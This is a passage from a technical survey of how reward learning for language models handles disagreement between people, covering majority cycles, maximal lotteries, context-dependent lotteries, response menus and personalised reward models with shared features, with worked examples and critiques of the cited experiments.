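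Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable in their setting. With more than three types, any loss that always leads to the correct policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree, if the loss depends on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. Developers who want to use all the data can instead train a reward model for each type, average the scores, and relabel the comparisons for DPO with the averages. This requires training and storing a model for every type.

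Shirali and colleagues tested training on unanimous labels with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of people, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. Compared with standard methods, which used one label per pair from a random type, it raised agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct training and from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models. To get each unanimous label, they drew new answers from all three types until all three agreed, which took at least three answers and often many more. The test therefore doesn't show which method is better for a fixed number of answers.

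## Choosing for a person who is only partly known

The cycle in the running example (40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB) is not a problem if a system knows everyone's ranking and can give different people different options. The system gives A to the ABC people, B to the BCA people and C to the CAB people, so everyone gets their first choice.

Compared with this policy, the pooled maximal lottery gives everyone the same odds: A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. It draws a person's favourite 34.5% of the time, which ties with the personalised policy, and otherwise draws something they like less. Counting ties as half, the personalised policy wins 82.75% of the time. It can beat the maximal lottery because the lottery is unbeaten only among policies that treat everybody alike.

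Most systems have much less information about a person than their full ranking. They might have only a language, a location or a few past choices. We call whatever the system observes about a person a *signal*. The system can't distinguish people with the same signal, so it has to treat them as a group.

### Signals that remove the cycle

Suppose the signal shows only whether somebody belongs to the ABC group. The system can give A to that group. The rest are 58% BCA and 42% CAB, so B is their Condorcet winner, preferred to each alternative by 58% of them. Neither group has a cycle. Giving A to the first group and B to the second gives 75% of people their first choice, but the CAB people get their last choice.

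Giving C to the second group would avoid this, because the CAB people would get their first choice and the BCA people their second. C would also win a Borda count, with 0.71 against 0.58 for B. Dividing the population has removed the cycle, but the system still has to decide whether to follow the majority in each group.

The result also depends on which ranking the signal identifies. The table shows what happens if each group gets its Condorcet winner.

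| Ranking the signal identifies | That group gets | Everyone else gets | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | A | B | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| BCA | B | A | 75% | 25% | 0% |
| CAB | C | A | 65% | 0% | 35% |

Identifying the BCA people works best, because the other two groups both prefer A to B, so A is a reasonable compromise between them.

A signal can remove a cycle without being perfectly reliable. A group that contains only these three rankings has a cycle exactly when each ranking makes up less than half of it. Suppose the signal identifies a person's ranking correctly 70% of the time, and is otherwise equally likely to give either of the other two. Most people in each of the three labelled groups then have the ranking on their label, so no group has a cycle, and 70% of people get their first choice. If the signal is right only 50% of the time, the group labelled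 CAB is 32% ABC, 28% BCA and 40% CAB, so its majority preference is still cyclic.

### Cycles that appear when a population is divided

More information can also reveal a cycle. Suppose half of a population ranks ABC, and the other half splits equally between ABC, BCA and CAB. Overall, two thirds of people rank A first, so A is the Condorcet winner. But a system that can tell the halves apart will find a cycle in the second half, with a two-thirds majority at each step.

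Giving A to everybody was unbeatable while nobody could see the signal. A rival that uses the signal can give A to the first half and C to the second, where two thirds prefer C to A. It ties in the first half and wins two thirds of the time in the second, which is 58% overall if a tie counts as half a win. The system can remove this advantage by using an equal lottery over A, B and C for the second half. But the lottery doesn't make people in that half better off on average. With either the lottery or A, a third of them get their first choice, a third their second and a third their last.

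Every group can have a cycle even when the whole population has none. Suppose one half of a population is 40% ABC, 30% BCA and 30% CAB, and the other half is 40% ACB, 30% CBA and 30% BAC. In the first half, majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the second half, majorities prefer the reverse for each pair. In the population as a whole, A beats both B and C by 55% to 45%.

Both effects occur because a population's majority margin is the average of its groups' margins, weighted by size. Khalaf and colleagues use this to show that a maximal lottery can be very sensitive to the mix of groups. The same happens in the population with an all-ABC group and an evenly split one. The pooled lottery always gives A if the all-ABC group makes up slightly more than a quarter of the population, but gives A and C about half the time each if it makes up slightly less.

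Prompt language is one real signal that separates people who disagree. Khalaf and colleagues grouped people in the LMArena votes by the language of their prompts. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two different language groups preferred opposite models 42–47% of the time. For example, the non-English groups liked Gemini 2.0 Flash much more than voters did overall.

They also propose a *robust lottery* for cases where everybody must get the same probabilities. It maximises the win rate in whichever group does worst. If we treat the three rankings in the running example as groups, a rival can give each group its favourite. The maximal lottery's win rate in the BCA group is then only 10%, counting ties as half a win, while choosing each option with probability one third gives a win rate of 17% in every group. On LMArena, the maximal lottery always chose Gemini 2.5 Pro,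 while the robust lottery spread its probability over four models. The robust lottery protects the worst-off group, but it doesn't use information about the individual user.

### A maximal lottery for each signal

Heymann (2025), in *Adaptive Preference Aggregation*, proposes choosing separately for each group of users that the system can distinguish. Each user u has fixed preferences, but the system never has full access to them. It has only a *user embedding* φ(u), a list of numbers that represents the available information about the user, such as demographic details or past choices. Users with different preferences can share an embedding, so their pooled answers can look cyclic.

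The goal is a policy π that takes an embedding and chooses an option, and that maximises

min over π′ of P(u likes π(φ(u)) at least as much as π′(φ(u))).

The rival policy π′ also depends on the embedding, so it can be tailored to each group. The best policy against such rivals uses a maximal lottery for each embedding. The possible rivals include policies that ignore the embedding, so this policy never loses to one that treats everybody alike.

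The formula needs a small correction because it counts a tie as a win for π, whereas the definition of a maximal lottery counts it as half a win. Suppose there are two options and 51% of people prefer X to Y. Maximising the formula as written gives X 51% of the time and Y 49%, whereas the maximal lottery always gives X. The maximal lottery is the target in both the algorithm and the experiments.

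Before the idea was used with embeddings, *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015) applied it to systems that learn from comparisons and can see some context, such as information about a web user. The method starts with a fixed collection of policies, such as a set of decision trees, and looks for a *von Neumann winner*, a random mix of policies that no policy in the collection beats. If the collection includes every way of assigning options to contexts, the mix amounts to a maximal lottery for each context. If the collection is more limited, the mix only has to be unbeaten on average across contexts, so it can be a bad choice in some of them.

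### The neural urn

To find these lotteries, Heymann adapts the urn process of Brandl and Brandt, in which voters compare two balls and relabel the loser. One urn for each embedding would be impractical if there were millions of embeddings, so a small neural network takes their place. Given an embedding, it returns the number of balls for each option. Training repeats these steps:

1. Pick a user at random and get the network's ball counts for their embedding.
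2. Draw two options, with probabilities proportional to the counts, and ask the user which they prefer.
3. Set a target with one more ball for the preferred option and one fewer for the other, but never below zero.
4. Adjust the network slightly so that its counts for this embedding move towards the target.
5. With a small probability, make another adjustment that replaces a ball drawn from the urn with an option chosen at random. This is the mutation step.

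In the running example with a signal for the ABC group, the network would represent two urns. The ABC urn would fill up with A. In the other urn, B beats both alternatives, so B would take over, apart from a few balls that mutation keeps adding.

If the embedding is just a group label, the process is close to running a separate urn for each group. With richer embeddings, one user's answer changes the counts for users with similar embeddings. The system then needs to ask fewer questions when those users have similar preferences, but it can choose badly when they don't.

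The counts keep circling in any group with a cycle, as they do in the original urn. Heymann therefore adds a *distillation* step, which trains a second network to predict, from a user's embedding, the first network's mix at the time that user appeared. For each embedding, the best prediction is the average mix over time, which smooths out the circling.

### What the experiments tested

The experiments in the main paper simulated users and options as points on a plane, and each user preferred whichever option was closer. The system was given only the grid square each user was in. In five runs, the distilled network won 50% of comparisons against the exact maximal lotteries for the squares. Against Borda winners, it won 62% in one run and 75–78% in the others.

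A score of 50% against a maximal lottery is the best possible, but it is weak evidence that the network has learned the lottery. In the running example, every option ties with the maximal lottery, so a policy that always gives A would also score 50%. The score is informative for squares with a Condorcet winner, because any other choice would score below 50%.

The Borda comparison is also hard to interpret, because Heymann describes computing Borda winners both for all users together and for each square, but the results table doesn't distinguish them. If the comparison used the single winner for all users, much of the advantage could come from personalisation and would exist with any sensible voting rule.

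A shorter workshop paper, *Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025), reports a smaller test. Users are placed in three-dimensional space, and the system receives only which of two groups each user belongs to. The majority in one group prefers an option that a reward model wouldn't select. The network recovered the correct maximal lottery for both groups.

None of these tests involved real people or a language model, and the options came from a short fixed list. The network had only two hidden layers of 32 units. Heymann calls for larger tests and for more work on when the method converges. He also notes that the method doesn't fully use the main idea behind recommender systems, which is that knowing one of a person's preferences helps to predict the others.

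### Learning from recorded comparisons

The neural urn has to select questions while it learns. Many developers instead have a log of old comparisons, in which each person saw only a few of the options. Ma and colleagues designed NashEval for such logs. It learns a lottery for each context, such as a prompt, a task or a user group.

The first stage estimates the majority margins in each context by training a model on the log to predict them, then correcting the predictions with the recorded answers. Suppose the model predicts a margin of 10 points for A over B, the true margin is 30, and the log includes this comparison 20% of the time. The recorded answers then exceed the prediction by 20 points on average. The method multiplies this difference by 5 to make up for the 80% of cases where the comparison is missing, so the correction averages 20 points over all cases and brings the estimate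 to the true margin of 30.

If the comparison's estimated frequency were wrongly 25%, the method would multiply by 4 and get 26 points instead of 30. So a large error remains only if the predictions and the estimated frequencies are both poor. The method requires that every needed comparison has some chance of appearing, and that nothing outside the recorded context affects both which comparisons appear and how people answer.

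In the second stage, a network learns to map a context directly to a lottery. Training minimises the margin by which the best possible opponent would beat the lottery. The game also includes a penalty that favours spreading out the probabilities, so the lottery changes gradually as the margins change. With a typical penalty at a strength of 0.1, a 52% majority between two options gives a 70/30 mix.

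Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on 8,742 prompts from RouterBench, a collection for choosing which language model should answer a prompt. They simulated preferences among ten models using three judges, each with transitive preferences. *Exploitability*, the margin by which the best opponent beats a policy, is a useful measure here.

| Method | Exploitability, RouterBench | Exploitability, driving |
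|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| NashEval without the correction | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| Bradley-Terry for each context, corrected | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

The driving test compared five simulated drivers in 256 situations. NashEval had the lowest exploitability in both tests, but the improvement on RouterBench was small, and the best opponent there would still win about 69% of the time (a margin of 0.380). The paper's own table shows that an uncorrected Bradley-Terry model beat NashEval on RouterBench by 1.4 points, which contradicts the paper's claim that NashEval beat every competitor head to head.

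Exploitability is a better test than the 50% result for the neural urn, because it would expose a policy that always gives A in a cycle. But the contexts in these two tests were prompts and driving situations. The tests show that lotteries can adapt to a context, but they do not show how well the method would work when the context describes a person.

### Letting the person choose

A system can also offer several responses and let the person pick. If it offers A and B in the running example, the ABC people pick A, the BCA people pick B, and the CAB people pick A because C isn't available. This gives 75% of people their first choice and 25% their second. A signal that identifies the BCA people would give the same result, but here people sort themselves by choosing.

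Offering A and C gives 65% of people their first choice, and offering B and C gives 60%. Nobody has to take their last choice from any of these menus, because each menu has two of the three options and at least one of them is not the person's worst.

With thousands of possible responses, a menu can't include everybody's favourite. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, ask how good a menu of k responses can be. They compare it with a rival that gives one response, and count a win whenever the person likes something on the menu at least as much. They prove that some policy, sampled k times independently, always wins at least

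k/(k + 1)

of the time, whatever the rival gives. This is 1/2 for one response, 2/3 for two and 90% for nine. *Universal alignment* is their name for the limit in which the win rate approaches 100%.

The proof uses a game with k + 1 players. Each player picks a policy and wins if a random person strictly prefers that player's response to all the others. The game has an equilibrium in which all players use the same policy. They then have equal chances of winning, and at most one can win, so each wins at most 1/(k + 1) of the time. No player can do better by switching policies. So if we treat one player as the rival and the other k as the menu, the rival beats the menu at most 1/(k + 1) of the time, whatever policy it uses.

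When the system offers two responses in the running example, the equilibrium policy draws A about 38% of the time, B 34% and C 28%. Two draws from it win at least 82% of the time against any single response. Two draws from the maximal lottery guarantee a win rate of only 74%, because they leave out B too often. Independent draws can also produce the same response twice. A system that always offered two different responses, choosing the pair with suitable probabilities, could guarantee 89%.

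The difference from NLHF is larger when there is a Condorcet winner, because every draw from the NLHF policy is then a copy of that winner. If 51% of people prefer X to Y, a menu of a hundred Xs wins 51% of the time against Y. Two draws from the equilibrium policy, which chooses X and Y with nearly equal probability, win at least 87.5% of the time. Cai and Zheng prove that in some populations, no number of draws from the NLHF policy can guarantee a win rate more than slightly over one half.

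### What the guarantee assumes

No method can improve on k/(k + 1) for every population. Suppose there are m responses and all rankings are equally common. A person is equally likely to prefer any one of ten responses, so a tenth response beats a menu of nine a tenth of the time. The rival might give a response that is already on the menu, which raises the best possible guarantee to k/(k + 1) · (1 + 1/m), but this increase is small when m is large.

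In the same population, with 1,000 responses, a menu of nine wins about 90% of its comparisons with any fixed response but includes a person's favourite only 0.9% of the time. A system with access to everybody's favourite would therefore beat the menu for about 99% of people. The guarantee is modest because it covers only rivals chosen using no more information about the person than the menu's designer has. If the prompt includes a signal about the user, the guarantee applies separately to each group of users with the same signal.

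The policy also depends on the size of the menu. If developers train for nine responses but show only one, the general guarantee falls from 90% to 10%. If the rival offers several responses too, the menu has to be longer. Against a rival that offers three, Cai and Zheng guarantee a win rate of 50% with a menu of five, or 70% with a menu of nine.

They haven't yet tested the approach on a language model. Their result for a limited number of training rounds requires storing the past policies, and their results for a single policy guarantee only eventual convergence.

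The biggest practical assumption is that people will read the whole menu and pick what they like best. Choosing between two short replies is easy, but few people would read nine essays. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) criticises work on sets of responses for assuming that users see the set, when in a conversation they usually get one response at a time. Cai and Zheng suggest that a small additional model could predict which response the user would pick from their characteristics and past interactions. The menu then stays hidden, and its value depends on how well the system predicts that person's preferences.

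## Learning each person's preferences from few comparisons

A system that could predict which response a person would pick wouldn't need to show them a menu. But people make only a few comparisons, and the number of possible preferences is huge. If a person could rank 100 responses to a prompt in any order, finding their full ranking would take at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, and finding just their favourite would take 99. Each new prompt would need a new set of comparisons.

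Training a separate reward model for each person isn't practical either. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues point out in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) that a reward model typically needs thousands of comparisons. PRISM, a widely used dataset of individual preferences, contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models, or about five conversations per person.

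Pooling everyone's answers solves the shortage of data but loses the differences between people. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. In the running example (40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB), a pooled reward model predicts 50% of people's choices correctly, and even the best single ranking predicts only 60%.

The methods in this section use everybody's answers to learn what people's preferences have in common, and each person's own answers to learn how that person differs. The data must record which answers came from the same person, but an anonymous ID is enough.

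### Shared features and personal weights

The most common design gives person u's score for a response y to a prompt x as

r_u(x, y) = w_u · φ(x, y).

Here φ(x, y) is a list of k numbers, the response's *features*, and w_u is a list of k weights. The dot means we multiply each feature by its weight and add the results. Everyone shares the same features but has their own weights. The probability that u prefers y to y′ is σ(w_u · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′))), where σ is the logistic function, so each person has their own Bradley-Terry model.

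In 2012, Neil Houlsby and colleagues applied an idea from recommender systems to pairwise comparisons, in a method called collaborative Gaussian processes. The method models each person's scoring function as a weighted sum of a few functions shared across people. It represents uncertainty about the shared functions with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions.

Three papers from early 2025 apply the design to language models: *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), and a paper by Shenfeld and colleagues. A recommender system can store features for every film in its catalogue, but nobody can list every possible response to every prompt, so all three papers use a neural network trained to calculate the features from the text.

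Bose and colleagues start from an existing reward model that turns each response into 4,096 numbers. Learning separate weights on those numbers for each of 1,000 people would mean estimating 4,096,000 unknowns. Using ten shared features reduces this to 50,960, with 40,960 to define the features and ten for each person.

### Two features are enough for a cycle

These models can produce the Condorcet paradox, but not with only one feature. In that case, everyone who isn't indifferent ranks the responses either by that feature or in reverse, depending on whether their weight is positive or negative, so the majority preference is whichever ranking more people hold.

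With two features, we can draw each response and each person as an arrow on a flat surface. Let all the arrows have length 1, with responses A, B and C at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°. A person's score for a response is then the cosine of the angle between their two arrows.

| Person | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at 30° | 0.87 | 0 | −0.87 | ABC |
| at 150° | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 | BCA |
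| at 270° | 0 | −0.87 | 0.87 | CAB |

If 40% of people are at 30°, 35% at 150° and 25% at 270°, the population has the cycle from the running example. Averaging the weights across people gives a short arrow at about 71°, with scores of 0.04 for A, 0.09 for B and −0.13 for C. This "average person" ranks the options BAC, as the pooled reward model does.

Restricting the weights can rule out the cycle. Bose and colleagues require each person's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With two features, only the weight on the first is then free to vary. As this weight rises from 0 to 1, the difference between any two responses' scores changes linearly, so it changes sign at most once. The preferences are therefore single-crossing, which rules out majority cycles. With three features, a cycle is possible again, for example if the features' scores rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB.

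The two-feature model also shows why a few answers can be enough. As we move a person's arrow round the circle, their ranking changes only when two responses tie, and each pair ties at two opposite angles. With n responses, there are therefore at most n(n − 1) rankings. For ten responses, that is at most 90 rankings, compared with 3,628,800 without the model. Seven well-chosen comparisons are enough to find a person's ranking among 90, while finding it among all 3,628,800 can take at least 22. However, the model can't represent anyone whose ranking isn't one of the 90.

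### Fitting the weights of a new person

Once the features exist, a new person's weights are the only unknowns. Shenfeld and colleagues choose the weights w that minimise

Σ log(1 + e^(−w · d)) + (β/2)·|w|².

For each comparison, d is the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's. The second term penalises large weights. This is an ordinary logistic regression. Its loss has a single minimum, so the fit doesn't depend on where the search starts.

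Suppose a new person in the two-feature example prefers A to B and B to C. Without a penalty, the weights would grow without limit, because larger weights always fit these two answers better. With β = 1, the best weights have length 0.63 and point at 30°, which gives the ranking ABC. The model predicts a 63% chance that the person would repeat each answer, and a 75% chance that they prefer A to C, a pair they haven't compared. Since the features apply to every prompt, the same weights also predict the person's choices on other prompts.

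Learning the features is harder, because training has to find the features and the weights together and can stop at a poor combination. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore start with a table with a row for each person and a column for each pair of responses. They get starting values from *singular value decomposition*, a standard method for approximating a table with a few patterns, then adjust the features and weights to fit the answers.

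Barreto and colleagues suggest that we can interpret each feature as a criterion people use, such as brevity. But a model can predict people's choices without its features matching any criterion they would recognise. If we rotate the whole circle, people and options together, every feature changes but every prediction stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues point out more generally that infinitely many sets of features and weights fit the same answers equally well.

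### How many people and how many answers

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, prove a limit on how much reward a person loses when the system has to estimate their preferences. Suppose N people each make n comparisons. If we leave out constants and some smaller terms, the loss is at most proportional to

√( k·S/(N·n) + (k + log N)/n ).

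S measures how many different reward models the features and weights could form. If the features are linear functions of an embedding with d numbers, S grows roughly with dk + Nk, compared with Nd for separate models. We compared these two totals above for 1,000 people.

All N·n comparisons help to learn the features, but each person's weights must be learned from their own n comparisons. Park and colleagues also prove that in the worst case no method can reduce the loss below a constant times √(k/n), however many other people take part. Halving this lower bound takes four times as many comparisons from the person, or a quarter as many features.

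The result assumes that everybody's true reward is a weighted sum of the same k features, and that people's weights vary in every direction. If everyone in the training data cared only about length, for example, the system couldn't learn a feature for tone or adapt to a new person who cares about it.

Barreto and colleagues study a different error, the gap between a model's average loss on its training data and its average loss across the whole population. For a given model and m people who each make n comparisons, the main part of their bound is

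√( (2g/m) · (W/n + B) ).

W is how much the loss varies across one person's comparisons, B is how much the average loss varies between people, and g depends only on how confident we want to be. More comparisons per person reduce the part of the bound that comes from W but not the part from B. If W and B are equal, 1,000 comparisons from 1,000 people give a bound about one-seventh as large as 1,000 comparisons from ten people.

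Barreto and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed budget, the bound is lowest with one comparison per person. But one comparison per person would work badly for training a model with personal weights, because some weights will always fit a single answer, whatever the features are, as long as they differ between the two responses. The data would contain almost no information about which features people share. At least two answers per person are necessary, for the same reason that pooled single answers can't reveal the mix of rankings. The more useful lesson from the bound is that hundreds of answers from a handful of annotators are a poor basis for features that should work for everybody.

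### Clusters and prototypes

A simpler approach is to sort people into K clusters and train one reward model for each. Park and colleagues assign each person to the cluster whose model best explains their answers. Using few clusters causes *bias*, because people with different preferences have to share a model. Adding clusters reduces this bias but leaves each model with fewer people's answers to learn from, which makes its estimates less reliable (higher *variance*).

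In the running example, three clusters fit everybody perfectly and two don't. But someone who has only said they prefer A to B fits the ABC and CAB clusters equally well, so adding clusters makes it harder to place people who have made few comparisons.

The bound that Park and colleagues prove for clustering tightens more slowly with data. Halving the part due to variance takes about 16 times as many comparisons per person, rather than four times as many. They attribute this mainly to their proof, which has to cover every possible assignment of people to clusters, so clustering may do better in practice than the bound.

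*PAL* (2024), by Daiwei Chen and colleagues, lets people fall between clusters. The system learns several *prototypes*, which are typical sets of preferences, and represents each person as a weighted mixture of them. In one version, the mixture gives the person an ideal point a_u, and they prefer responses whose features f(y) are closer to it. This is similar to the shared-feature design, because

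−|f(y) − a_u|² = 2a_u · f(y) − |f(y)|² − |a_u|².

The last term is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect the ranking. That leaves a weighted sum with personal weights 2a_u, plus a term that is the same for everybody. If all the responses have feature vectors of equal length, as A, B and C do on the circle, the closest response is also the one with the highest weighted sum. Bose and colleagues show that a second version of PAL, in which the ideal point also depends on the prompt, is a special case of the formula for r_u.

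### Inferring a person from a few answers

Logistic regression with a simple penalty doesn't use information about other people's weights. Suppose a new person in the two-feature example has said only that they prefer A to B. The fit puts them at 330°, which gives ACB, a ranking that nobody in the running example holds. A better guess would use the known mix of rankings in the population. The person's answer rules out BCA, leaving a 62% chance that they rank ABC and a 38% chance that they rank CAB.

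*Variational preference learning* (VPL) tries to learn this kind of inference from data. Poddar and colleagues introduced it in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). It works as follows:

1. A neural network called the encoder reads a person's comparisons and returns a probability distribution over a *latent variable* z, a list of numbers that represents their preferences.
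2. The system draws a value of z from this distribution.
3. A second network takes z and a response, and returns a score.

Training adjusts both networks so that the scores predict people's choices. The random draw in step 2 trains the second network to give sensible scores for a range of z values, which should help with new people.

VPL can represent preferences that aren't weighted sums, and its encoder processes a new person's answers without any fitting. But without fitting, the result can only be as good as the encoder. When Bose and colleagues gave VPL more answers from new people, its latent variable hardly changed and its accuracy barely improved, while accuracy with personal weights kept rising.

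### Choosing which questions to ask

The number of answers a system needs also depends on which questions it asks. If we know that a person belongs to the running example's population, one answer is sometimes enough to identify their ranking, and two always are. The best first question is the one that divides people most evenly, which here is the comparison between C and A. It immediately identifies the 40% who rank ABC, so the average is 1.60 questions, compared with 1.65 when starting with A and B and 1.75 when starting with B and C.

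Shenfeld and colleagues choose questions by how uncertain the model is about the answer. They keep a matrix H, which grows with each answer:

H = Σ p(1 − p)·d dᵀ + β·I.

For each past comparison, d is the difference in features and p is the predicted probability of the answer. I is the identity matrix. For a new pair with feature difference d, the uncertainty is proportional to √(dᵀ H⁻¹ d), which is large when past answers give little information about the direction of d. In the two-feature example, after one answer about A and B, the square root is 1.36 for the same pair and 1.65 for either of the other pairs, so the system next asks about a pair that includes C. In the full method, a language model writes two new responses that differ as much as possible in the most uncertain direction. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to find a person's weights.

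*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of questions further by assuming that people never make mistakes. Its method, UserAlign, picks a response from a fixed pool for a single prompt. It keeps the set of weights that could still be correct, and each answer cuts that set with a straight line. On the circle, preferring A to B leaves only the half from 240° through 0° to 60°, and preferring B to C leaves the half from 0° to 180°. Together, the answers leave the arc from 0° to 60°, where everybody ranks ABC.

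UserAlign always compares its current best guess with the response that could beat it by the largest amount under some weights in the set, and stops when this amount is small enough. It uses existing text or image embeddings as features, so it needs no data from other people, but it starts again with each new prompt.

Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign on 960 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants played a role in half the sessions and followed their own preferences in the other half. UserAlign chose from a pool of either 20 responses to a question about food or 40 images. Participants then compared its choice with the model's default response. The table shows how often UserAlign's choice won when people followed their own preferences.

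| Task | Questions | Random choice | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from asking people any questions at all. The two methods that ask questions have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so UserAlign's advantage over random questions is within the margin of error for images and only suggestive for food. For comparison, a simple knockout would find a consistent person's favourite among 20 responses in 19 questions.

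Assuming perfect answers is also risky. If people make a mistake one time in ten, ten answers are all correct only 35% of the time, and a single mistake can remove the true weights from the set. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task. When no weights fit all the answers, the method uses its best estimate.

### How much personalisation improves predictions

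Bose and colleagues compared LoRe, their version of the shared-feature design, with a pooled reward model, VPL and PAL on three datasets. For each dataset, they learned the features from one group of people, then adapted to each person in a second group using a few of that person's answers. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted the second group's choices.

| Dataset | Answers per new person | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
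|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most distinct users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, most mixed users | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| TL;DR summaries | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PRISM test had 643 people in each group. For the first group, whose answers were used in training, the pooled model was correct 64.0% of the time, VPL 64.6%, PAL 70.8% and LoRe 71.0%. PAL did nearly as well as LoRe on these people but worse than the pooled model on new ones, which suggests that it had learned the training users' individual answers instead of something that carries over to others.

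The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for four answers per person. Some of it could come from better shared features rather than the personal weights. To check, one could give every new person the average weights of the training users and measure how much accuracy falls. Bose and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the number of answers, so at least part of the gain must come from the personal weights.

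The TL;DR test used 20 annotators in each group. With 150 comparisons from each training user, the gain for new people was only 2.4 points. With 100 each, the gain was 6.2 points, mainly because the pooled model did worse.

Barreto and colleagues ran a larger simulation. They defined 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, and each simulated user either liked or disliked each property, which gives 8,192 possible users. The model had to learn its own features from the users' choices between responses in UltraFeedback, a dataset with about 61,000 training examples. After ten answers from each of 500 new users, the model predicted about 70% of their choices.

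When Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a pooled reward model to a person's ten answers, the result did no better than the unadapted model. They conclude that a model trained without user labels doesn't learn the features that people disagree about. But LoRe also starts from a pooled reward model's embeddings, and it works. So the embeddings may contain the information, and ten answers may be too few to find it unless other people's answers have already narrowed the search.

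They also gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten examples of a simulated user's choices and asked them to predict the next one. Both performed at chance. This isn't good evidence about what current models can infer from a real person's answers, because both models are from 2024 and the simulated users' tastes were arbitrary combinations that real people may not have.

Better predictions matter only if they lead to better responses. Barreto and colleagues used the personal scores to choose among up to 40 responses, and simulated users preferred these choices to those made with pooled scores. Shenfeld and colleagues tested real people, who preferred personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time. This test doesn't separate the effect of personalisation from the effect of optimising responses in general. A comparison with responses optimised for the average person would be more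 informative.

### Where the gains shrink

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets and found that the results depend heavily on how much people disagree.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% disagree with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 98% |
| TL;DR | 5, real | 49% | 27% |
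| PersonalLLM | 8, simulated | 87% | 16% |

When users disagreed strongly, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. The best method overall learns an embedding for each user ID and trains on two predictions at once, one for the specific user and one for a generic user. It improved on training a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%. Separate models were a strong baseline because each dataset had at most eight users and tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. With four answers per person, as in PRISM, each model would have almost no training data.

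Dong and colleagues point out that personalisation has less room to improve on a pooled model when that model already predicts well or when people answer inconsistently. In the TL;DR data, the majority's choice matches each annotator's choice on 81–87% of pairs. Dong and colleagues think human consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9. If this means that people would repeat 90% of their choices, and their errors are independent, even a perfect model could predict only about 95% of choices. Personalisation could then add 8 to 14 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that always predicts the majority's choice.

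The pooled model that Bose and colleagues trained on TL;DR was much less accurate, predicting about 64% of choices. Learning the majority preference better might therefore have improved accuracy more than personalisation did. The comparison is rough, because the two papers selected different annotators and each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. But it suggests that a weak reward model can be a bigger problem than disagreement between annotators.

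Personalisation can also make a reward model worse at judging qualities that everyone needs in an answer. Dong and colleagues tested the personalised models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers better answers in chat, reasoning and safety. Scores for safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. A person's comparisons about style contain little information about whether an answer is correct or dangerous, so fitting the model closely to them can damage what it had already learned.

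### How realistic the simulated users are

Most of the largest gains come from simulated users who fit the methods' assumptions exactly. Bose and colleagues created their PersonalLLM users by taking weighted averages of ten existing reward models, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. LoRe assumes that preferences have this form. Each comparison was between the responses that the user scored highest and lowest out of eight, which makes the choices easier to predict than typical ones.

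In Barreto and colleagues' main simulation, each user's scores are also weighted sums of shared features, and users never make mistakes. In a second experiment, existing reward models stood in for users, and the method had to predict one model's choices after training on the others. It matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. The experiment included only examples where at least three reward models disagreed with the majority, so it doesn't show how much personalisation would help on ordinary prompts. Barreto and colleagues expect larger gains with real individuals, because each reward model already averages over many people.

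Bose and colleagues note a different problem with real data, which is that researchers can't ask the people in an old dataset what they think of newly generated responses. Researchers often use a language model as the judge instead, but if it was trained on pooled preferences, it will tend to rate what the majority likes higher. A response personalised for someone with unusual tastes could then score badly because it matches those tastes. The tests by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Pădurean and colleagues avoid this by asking the people themselves, though only shortly after those people had answered the questions.

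### People whose preferences change or form loops

Every method in this section gives each person a score for each response, so it treats each person's preferences as transitive. Most also assume that these preferences stay the same. Stanford's *Aggregation* lists several reasons why choices may not reveal stable preferences, including habit and tiredness. Doctors' prescribing patterns, for example, change during the day. A system that learned from their late-afternoon decisions might treat the effects of fatigue as a preference.

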